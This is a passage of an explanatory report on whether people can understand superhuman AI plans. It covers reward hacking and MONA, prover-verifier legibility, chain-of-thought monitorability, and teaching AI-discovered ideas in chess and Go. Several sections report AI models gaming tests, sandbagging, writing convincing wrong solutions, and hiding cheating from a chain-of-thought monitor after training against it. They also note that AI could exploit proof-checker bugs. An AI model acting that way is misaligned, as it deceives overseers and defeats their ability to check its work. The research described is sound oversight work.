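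The case for waiting has weakened since then. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and coordinated autonomous cyberattacks. It finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. MONA would address only the part of this behaviour that training over several steps had rewarded.

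### Replication and later work

The camera game was the easiest of the three tasks for others to study because its code is public. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, confirmed the original contrast using results that Farquhar and colleagues had released, without repeating their full training. Heath then examined what happens if the approval comes from a program that has to learn what good behaviour looks like. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of play, one to predict proper behaviour and the other to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

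| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it also seldom completed the task, so it had few chances to cheat. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings just once. With more training, it might become competent or start to cheat. The 99.9% figure is not a realistic target for a superhuman planner, because it depended on approval calculated from a perfect solution.

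No published test of MONA appears to use a language model larger than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Shah and Farquhar (2026) include MONA in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, which covers two years of research, but mention no later experiment with it. Most of their team's work on helping weaker overseers is now on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that an overseer can judge who is right. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) names MONA as a way to address deception by AI agents. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, leaves reward hacking over many steps to future work.

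Another paper, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), tests a way to keep what an AI learns readable to people. A program improves the written instructions given to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model, instead of changing the model itself. If the program finds a cheat that works, it has to write the cheat into the instructions, where a person can look for it. The researchers compare this method with reinforcement learning on the same model, measuring how often the model cheats and how much of the cheating a monitor catches.

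## What does it cost to make an AI's solutions and reasoning readable?

The MONA experiments couldn't show how much capability people give up by restricting an AI to strategies they understand. Other researchers have measured a narrower effect, the drop in a language model's accuracy when developers train it to write solutions people can check. They call this drop the legibility tax.

### Prover-verifier games

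In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured how much accuracy a model loses on grade-school maths problems when it is trained to write readable solutions. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible.

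They then tried a method with two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. The researchers instruct the prover to play one of two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct, and the sneaky prover earns it for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as correct. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from both roles to make it harder to fool.

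The helpful prover's reward depends on *v*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem. If *v* is positive, a correct solution gets *v* and a wrong one gets −*v*. Otherwise the reward is −1, whether or not the solution is correct. A correct solution that scores slightly below average therefore gets −1, while a wrong one with a *v* of 0.2 gets −0.2. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without checking any maths.

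In later rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. One problem is to work out what two flatmates will each pay for paint. The sneaky prover correctly adds up the area of the rooms to get 1,150 square feet, then divides by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. In its solution, the flatmates therefore buy four gallons instead of three, and every later step follows correctly from that mistake.

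Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Training the model only for correct answers made its solutions slower and harder for people to judge. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could check its solutions about as well as those of the model it started from. The helpful prover solved many more problems than that starting model, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies of the helpful prover and the model trained only for correct answers as 60% and 80% respectively, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points.

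Writing for a small verifier model also helped people, but the results depended on the verifier's size. The main experiments used a verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover. With one a tenth of that size, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. With one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Poor tuning may explain some of this. But if there is a real lower limit on the verifier's size relative to the prover, the method would stop working once planners became too much more capable than whoever checks them.

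The training also produces a model, the sneaky prover, that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. In a pilot study, people caught fewer of its mistakes in later rounds. The study had only ten judges, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged they may have overstated the tax, because their prover had to find the answer in the same text it wrote for the verifier. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tested this idea with small, older models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier, penalizing the translator for changing the final answer. As before, a sneaky version of the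 translator tried to make wrong answers convincing.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Older method, with one model solving and explaining | 22.3% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |

The translator lost about one problem in a test of 1,024, while the older method fell almost 35 percentage points short of the solver. Kim and Lee point out that the older method could not reason before writing its solution, which may have caused part of that gap.

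Separating solving from translating avoids nearly all the loss of accuracy because the solver's text no longer has to be easy to check. Trying three approaches, for example, may help a model find the answer but makes the solution harder to check. The solver can try all three, and the translator can present only the one that worked. The translator already has the answer, so accuracy can fall only if the translator changes it, which happened in 0.2% of test cases. The near-zero loss therefore follows almost directly from the design. Whether people can check the translations is less certain, because Kim and Lee tested no human readers. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured.

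People seem to find rewritten reasoning easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people each rated one of four kinds of explanation. Raw chains of thought from DeepSeek R1 scored 3.46 out of 5 for how well readers understood the reasoning, and summaries of them scored 4.55, though readers were only rating their own understanding. Three of the four models that the researchers trained learned most from the raw version, so what helps a model reach an answer can differ from what helps a reader.

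### Does the translation give the real reasons?

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. A translation can meet that standard even if its reasoning is unrelated to how the solver found the answer. In arithmetic this hardly matters, because whether a solution is valid doesn't depend on how the solver found it.

A translator that changes an AI's reasoning is a bigger problem when the AI is proposing a plan, because reviewers can check only part of the case for a plan. Suppose a vaccine planner put schools first only to raise its count of reported vaccinations. A translator could keep that recommendation but replace the reason with a claim that vaccinating children protects their grandparents. If that claim were false, reviewers wouldn't see the real reason, which would have made them suspicious of the plan.

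Translation also does not improve the answers. Kim and Lee's solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and its translator had to produce arguments for those answers too. Their training penalised wrong solutions that the verifier rated especially convincing, but they could do this only because they knew the right answers.

### Two meanings of "monitorability tax"

People can also look for the real reasons in the chain of thought. A model's reasoning is monitorable if a reader, usually another AI system, can use it to predict what the model will do. OpenAI has used "monitorability tax" for two different downsides of keeping reasoning monitorable.

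*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how an OpenAI model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. It ended programs before all the tests had run, or skipped the tests. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the cheating model's chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the actions and final output.

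Baker and colleagues then trained another model to pass the tests without alerting a monitor that read its reasoning. At first, the model cheated less and solved more problems honestly. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but the monitor caught almost none of it. The model described sensible-looking checks in its chain of thought, then altered a test so that it would pass.

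The monitorability tax here is the improvement that developers forgo by not putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues do not quantify it. They suggest giving users a summary written by a separate model, so that developers don't have to train the reasoning itself to be presentable. A translator could therefore reduce this tax as well as the legibility tax. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), AI researchers jointly ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

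OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computing needed when a smaller model reasons for longer to match a larger one. The researchers trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its chain of thought was more informative, but it used more computing. As an invented example, suppose a large model writes 1,000 words at 10 units of computing each, which uses 10,000 units. If a small model needs 8,000 words at 2 units each to match it, it uses 16,000 units, so the tax is 60%.

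A developer could instead use the extra computing to let the large model reason for longer, which would give slightly better performance but less informative reasoning. OpenAI reports no single figure for the loss in performance or in how informative the reasoning is. It trained each model only once, and one of them did not fit the trend. The performance tests covered maths, science and coding, much like the training, and OpenAI did not include users' waiting time in the comparison.

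A chain of thought may become less informative even if developers avoid putting pressure on it, because a larger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's tests already show this decline in GPT-6 Astra, according to the safety report quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*.

### How good are the measurements?

OpenAI's December study used 13 kinds of test in 24 settings. A monitor's score is the share of target behaviour it detects multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so detecting 90% and clearing 80% gives a score of 0.72.

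In one test for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, a model's reasoning appeared to become less monitorable late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this apparent decline was a statistical error. By then the model was hardly sandbagging, and the calculation counted chance variation as sandbagging that the monitor had missed. They now use some samples to choose the problems and others to calculate the score. With this correction, too few valid problems remain late in training to report a result.

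Another test sets programming tasks with limits that are supposedly impossible to meet, and counts every pass as cheating. But the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash met a 96-character limit honestly, with a 93-character program. A monitor that correctly judged this program honest would have been scored as wrong.

Even accurate scores would measure only whether a monitor can predict particular kinds of behaviour. Guan and colleagues argue that the chain of thought need not contain everything the model computed. It can leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, for example, if the monitor already knows this. That standard is reasonable for catching cheating, but someone who wants to understand a plan also needs to know which reasons led the model to choose it.

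Readable text may not reveal which steps in a model's reasoning determine its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied a geometry solution in which a model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. They had the model finish the problem 50 times from each point in its reasoning and measured how often it reached the same final answer. The first doubt, about the problem's set-up, made no difference. The second, about the coordinates of one point, raised the rate from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences looked equally important, and AI judges were generally poor at identifying the decisive steps from the text.

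### Capable, faithful and readable: can developers have all three?

One argument against process supervision is that developers can have only two of three things: superhuman capability, a faithful record of the system's reasoning, and a record that people can read. A faithful record of superhuman reasoning would be too complicated to follow, so a readable one would have to leave out or misrepresent some of what the system did. Requiring the record to be both faithful and readable would limit the system to ideas that people can follow.

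Chess endgame databases list the best move for every position with only a few pieces left, and no short explanation covers all of these moves. Someone can say that a move brings the rook into play, but this does not explain why it wins when a similar move draws. Supporters of process supervision can reply that a system of roughly human ability would still be useful, including for safety research, if people could read and rely on its reasoning.

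The maths results loosely fit this argument. Training for correct answers alone gave accurate but unintelligible solutions, while training one model to both solve and explain gave readable solutions with more mistakes. The translator gave accurate and perhaps readable solutions that may not contain the solver's reasons. But these results are weak evidence, because every grade-school problem has a short solution that people can follow. The loss of accuracy must have come from the training method, which is why a better method could remove it. Translation cannot remove the loss when no short explanation exists, as with many endgame positions and perhaps the January vaccine reserve.

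Below that limit, the trade-off varies between models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the opening parts of 84,000 chains of thought from 12 stronger models and measured how often they could then finish the problem. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh in helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was only −0.39. Kimi's reasoning was among the longest, so it took longer to read. All the readers were AI models, and people might have ranked the reasoning differently.

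Developers can also train for monitorability directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sample several chains of thought for the same prompt and reward each one for making its own output more predictable. The reward, before an adjustment for length, is

log (probability of the output given its own chain of thought) − log (average probability of that output given each sampled chain)

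Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 given the chain of thought that led to it, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 given three other chains. The average of all four is 0.4, so the first chain's reward is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If all four probabilities were the same, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would not help anyone predict the output. The method uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

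Anwar and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS-120B after training it to write shorter reasoning. On hard science questions, that training had lowered monitorability slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale scored by an AI judge. The method recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length. Performance stayed the same or improved on two other sets of questions. In another experiment, they started with a small model that had learned to hide its cheating. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37% afterward, so it still missed most of the cheating that remained.

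The method makes a chain of thought more informative about the output, but not necessarily a complete account of the reasons for it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) instead builds a language model from internal units designed to be readable, without losing quality, but readable units are still far from a readable argument for a plan.

### From short problems to real plans

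A reader can check a grade-school solution using only the problem and some arithmetic. In the paint example, they can redo the division and find the mistake. A water plan also depends on claims about rainfall and sediment, and an engineer can follow every step from those claims without knowing whether the claims are true.

Plans are also much longer. If a 400-page plan contained five short solutions per page, an engineer could check all 2,000 in 25 hours at 45 seconds each. An engineer who judged 99% of them correctly would still misjudge 20, and could also miss problems in how the parts interact.

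Kirchner and colleagues needed problems with known answers to train their models, and a thirty-year water plan has no known answer. Developers could instead train a translator on maths and code and hope it also learns to write clear plans. Kirchner and colleagues think training on varied subjects might make this work, but they used only one set of maths problems.

The participants in the experiment also had an easier job than a plan's reviewers, because they only had to decide whether a solution was correct, not say how the answer would change if the flatmates bought a different paint. A legibility tax near zero is therefore evidence that developers can get checkable arithmetic with little loss of performance, but only weak evidence that they can get plans that meet the comprehension requirement.

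Developers could still let a planner reason freely, translate its plan for reviewers, and test whether the reasons given in the translation affected the plan. If the stated reason for vaccinating schoolchildren first is that it protects their grandparents, reviewers can ask the planner for a new plan on the assumption that the vaccine does not stop transmission. If the planner still puts schoolchildren first, the translation probably left out the real reason. If it switches to the over-65s, transmission affected its choice, though it may have had other reasons too.

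## Can people be taught what superhuman systems have discovered?

Readers may lack an idea that a plan depends on, even when a translator has put the planner's reasoning into clear prose. If people can learn the idea, they can understand plans that use it, and the restriction gives up less capability. The best evidence on whether people can learn such ideas comes from board games, because machines have beaten the best players for years and can evaluate every move.

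### Finding ideas inside a chess program

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that strong players don't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They set aside the first because people cannot learn to calculate as fast as a computer.

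AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through the moves that could follow. When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in these numbers, given by one weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

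To find a direction, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with lines that its search considered and rejected. They look for weights *v* such that

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's list of numbers at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the list at the same step of a rejected line. The method favours weights that are mostly zero, so that each direction captures a single idea. As an invented example, suppose the network produced only three numbers, and they were (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (3, 1, 1) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so the second number may reflect a reason for the choice. The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 numbers. They took their positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move,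 because those positions were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late.

Many of the directions were useless for teaching, because they matched ideas that players already knew or fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another program could learn each concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on a concept's positions. The learning test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

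The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in the network's response to AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in its response to human games. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was always closer, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

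Because of the filters, the grandmasters saw only ideas that another program had already learned from a few examples. Their results can therefore show that some superhuman ideas are teachable, but not how many. The 2% figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, since the filters also removed familiar ideas and flukes.

### Four grandmasters

The four participants all held or had held world titles. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

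| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The earlier version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%. Together, the players went from 25% to 47%, so they still missed more than half the puzzles after the lesson. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time, so luck is a possible explanation, though not the most likely one.

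The experiment also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, although they think players this experienced are less easily influenced. They could have tested this by showing other grandmasters random lines from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student program. Without a control group, the study can't show that people learned more from the machine's lines than they would have from practice, which is the comparison in Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

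The scores may understate what the players learned. In their written comments on the final puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. They also had to find the plan themselves, whereas a reviewer under the comprehension requirement is given the plan and has to understand why it works.

One of the puzzles shows what such an idea looks like. White has to bring out a bishop, and the grandmaster put it on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves it further along the same diagonal, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only change is that Black's pawn now stands one square further forward, in front of the place where Black's king will shelter. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, trading nine points for six by the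 usual count. This leaves White better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained that it gave White a target for a later pawn advance. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept, then solved two of the four new ones. The explanation of the queen sacrifice also meets the standard proposed earlier for reviewers, because it includes the condition that would make the plan a mistake.

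Teaching failed with another concept, in which AlphaZero was a pawn down and kept gaining space instead of winning the pawn back. A grandmaster found the right move in the first round but rejected a similar one in the last round because Black could bring a rook over to protect the extra pawn. According to AlphaZero's analysis, the rook is badly placed there. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give material and the king's safety more weight than AlphaZero does, so learning a concept may mean giving up a rule that usually works.

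A health department could use the same method for the January vaccine reserve. It could show epidemiologists simulated winters in which holding back a tenth of the doses helped and others in which it did harm. It could then test them on new simulated winters. If they learned to tell the two kinds apart, they could start to say when the reserve would be a mistake. They would still need evidence from outside the simulation that real winters follow the same pattern.

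### Passing a strategy from person to person

Reviewers change jobs, so an organisation can rely on an idea only if people pass it on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people recruited online. Each person made ten moves through a network of linked points, and each link gained or lost some number of points. Someone who avoided losses could usually earn 200 points per move, for a maximum of

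10 × 200 = 2,000

The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 points each:

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Half the groups were entirely human. In the other half, three players in the first generation were machines trained on 1,000 networks in about five minutes. From the second generation on, people saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them, and then tried to solve the same network themselves. Every network was new to them, so they could not succeed by memorising a route.

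Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People in all 15 mixed groups learned it from the machines. Nine of these groups kept it in every later generation, after the machines had gone, and the other six lost it. When the researchers asked how they had played, between 30% and 50% of the people in the mixed groups described accepting losses. Some of the rest may have followed the strategy without being able to state it, like the students who applied a rule correctly but misnamed the family relation it defined.

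Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change how people solve problems. The discovery must be hard enough that people would rarely find it themselves, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help but could not learn strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The researchers' computer simulations also fit these conditions, since good strategies died out when they were hard to pass on or when random variation in the rewards hid their advantage.

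The third condition is a serious problem for plans with slow results. Players saw everyone's scores within minutes, and 87% of learners chose the highest scorer available. A city's engineers would have to wait years to see whether a half-empty reservoir prevents shortages, and one wet decade could make a bad rule look good. The winning strategy, accepting small losses early to reach larger gains, also fits in a sentence. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep a simple idea they would rarely have discovered. Even with these advantages, six of 15 groups lost it within four generations of learners.

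### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

Outside the laboratory, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a superhuman Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. Move quality had been roughly flat for decades, then rose after programs overtook the best players. Professionals also played new moves more often, and a larger share of those moves were good.

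*Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This natural experiment makes it less likely that players improved at that time for other reasons. The review also describes research in which move quality stayed fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off.

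The timing is informative because AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol, including Move 37, had been public since March 2016. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out that players could then only study the moves AlphaGo had played, whereas with a program of their own they could try any move and see how it changed the chance of winning. Players seem to have learned more from testing moves than from studying AlphaGo's games, and reviewers of AI plans might also learn more if they could test alternatives.

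Some professionals learned more from the programs than others. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became the most popular after 2017 had hardly ever appeared before, and it soon made up 18.7% of all those played. The strongest tenth of professionals changed their play more than the weakest tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that the programs show which move is best without explaining why, so players need a lot of knowledge to make sense of it. They add that the best players had nobody else to learn from.

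The apparent size of the change depends on what researchers count. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no new family of openings appeared. Players had already explored most of the openings that the programs favour. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gives a similar account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the traditional corner patterns during training, then replaced some with its own, which professionals now study. People had to learn corrections to knowledge they already shared with the machine, which is easier than learning an unfamiliar subject.

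Players can memorise what a program recommends, so better moves don't prove better understanding. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, chooses the same move as the AI over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Michelle Kim reports in a 2026 article for *MIT Technology Review*, quoted on the TalkChess forum, that even top players don't understand all of the AI's moves.

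Imitation also makes players more alike. Choi and colleagues found that the four most popular corner patterns rose from between 8% and 13% of those played to as much as 37%. This could be a problem for a review team whose members all learned their subject from the same planner, because they may share its mistakes and fail to notice when a plan depends on one.

Even after this learning, people remain far behind. Beheim reports that no human has had a Go rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard rating formula, a player that far behind would expect to win fewer than one game in a thousand. These ratings measure how well people play, and people may be able to follow many plans they could never have found. But years of study with superhuman programs have clearly not taught people everything those programs can do.

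### Useful answers that taught people little

Brinkmann and colleagues use AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a machine discovery that people have not absorbed. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need to know the shape to work out what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts shapes at a superhuman level, but Brinkmann and colleagues say it has not yet given scientists new intuitions about folding, whereas AlphaGo and AlphaZero gave people new intuitions about games. The researchers did not measure what biologists have learned.

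A comprehension requirement could still let people use AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. If a planner proposes a drug because its molecule fits a pocket in a protein, chemists can understand that reason without knowing how AlphaFold found the pocket. They can treat the predicted shape like an instrument reading, provided that somebody has checked such predictions against shapes measured in the laboratory, but there is no equivalent check for the January reserve.

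Clear cases of scientists learning a general principle from an AI's design are harder to find. Dharna and colleagues mention algorithms that proposed quantum optics experiments, which researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. The validation shows that the designs worked, but a laboratory can build a working design without learning how to produce the next one. Mathematics is more encouraging, since people have simplified some proofs that AI systems found.

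### How much of the cost can teaching remove?

The grandmasters missed 75% of the puzzles before a short lesson and 53% after it, so the lesson closed a little under a third of the gap between them and AlphaZero. This rough estimate could be too high for superhuman plans in general, because the players were among the best in the world and the researchers had selected teachable concepts. It could be too low for people reviewing a plan, because following a plan is easier than finding one, and the players had little time. Teaching probably recovers a useful part of the lost capability when a plan depends on a few ideas that experts can test for themselves, but much less when the plan is good because of an enormous calculation with no simple pattern behind it.

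Learning also has to keep up with discovery. Suppose an AI planner finds 20 useful new ideas a year and a city's engineers can learn five. After four years, the engineers know 20 of the 80 ideas. They may lose little if they chose the 20 most valuable and most good plans need only one new idea. But the loss grows quickly if plans combine ideas. If each plan needs three ideas, drawn at random from the 80, the engineers will understand only about one plan in 64 (¼ × ¼ × ¼).

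Dividing the ideas among the engineers would help only if someone also understood how the ideas interact. More teachers and better explanations would help the engineers learn faster, but the gap may still widen if the planner also improves every year. The city could limit the planner to ideas its engineers have already learned, and next teach them the idea that would let them understand the most valuable rejected plan.

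## Can a machine-checked proof replace understanding?

Mathematicians now rely on some theorems because computers have checked every step of the proof, even though nobody has yet learned the ideas in it. If plans could be checked the same way, a city could safely carry out a plan its engineers did not understand, provided the planner had proved it safe.

### What a proof checker does

A formal proof includes every step, even those mathematicians usually leave for readers to fill in, so a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing such proofs, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone writes the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, cites the rule that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), and concludes that the sum is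 twice a whole number. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

Someone who trusts the kernel can accept a proof without following it or trusting its author, but still needs to know what the theorem states. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A line of code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the line as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

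A statement that is weaker than its author intended is more dangerous, because it may be true and have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of them, the code did not state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily have been misled.

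### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, as stated in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), is that the number of primes up to *n* never differs by much more than √*n* from the number expected if each integer *x* had a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, about 130 fewer than this estimate.

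On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining it, and Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. At five seconds a line, a person would need almost 12 years of full-time work to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent program checked it in 28 minutes.

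The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They gave their reasons in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several checking programs had accepted the proof. Loeffler and Stoll had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody had written the statement to suit this proof.

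Several programs checked the proof because any one of them could contain a bug. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug to prove a false statement. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, but that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. His checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

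On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves the same five theorems and passed every check. Reading it at five seconds a line would take about 106 hours, though hardly anyone could understand it at that speed. Sernau's team also released an edition that is meant to be more readable and is about four times as long.

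### What would the requirement have forbidden?

The comprehension requirement applies to plans, so it would not have stopped anyone from publishing Alpöge's proof, but it might have stopped people from acting on it. Cryptographic software needs large prime numbers, and in 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for them. The test never mistakes a composite number for a prime if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof establishes the cases of the hypothesis that the test needs, so a planner could now recommend the test with a guarantee that it works.

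If the requirement covered every reason behind a plan, engineers could not rely on the theorem's guarantee for Miller's test until somebody understood the proof, which Aaronson expects will probably take years. The delay would do little harm in this case, because other fast tests already work extremely well, but it would also do little for safety. Engineers who understand Miller's test know what the theorem contributes to it and that the theorem will remain true, so they can treat it as an established fact, much as chemists can use a protein shape confirmed in the laboratory.

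A proof can replace understanding here because a theorem stays true when conditions change. Engineers can therefore meet the standard proposed earlier for reviewers without understanding the proof.

### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

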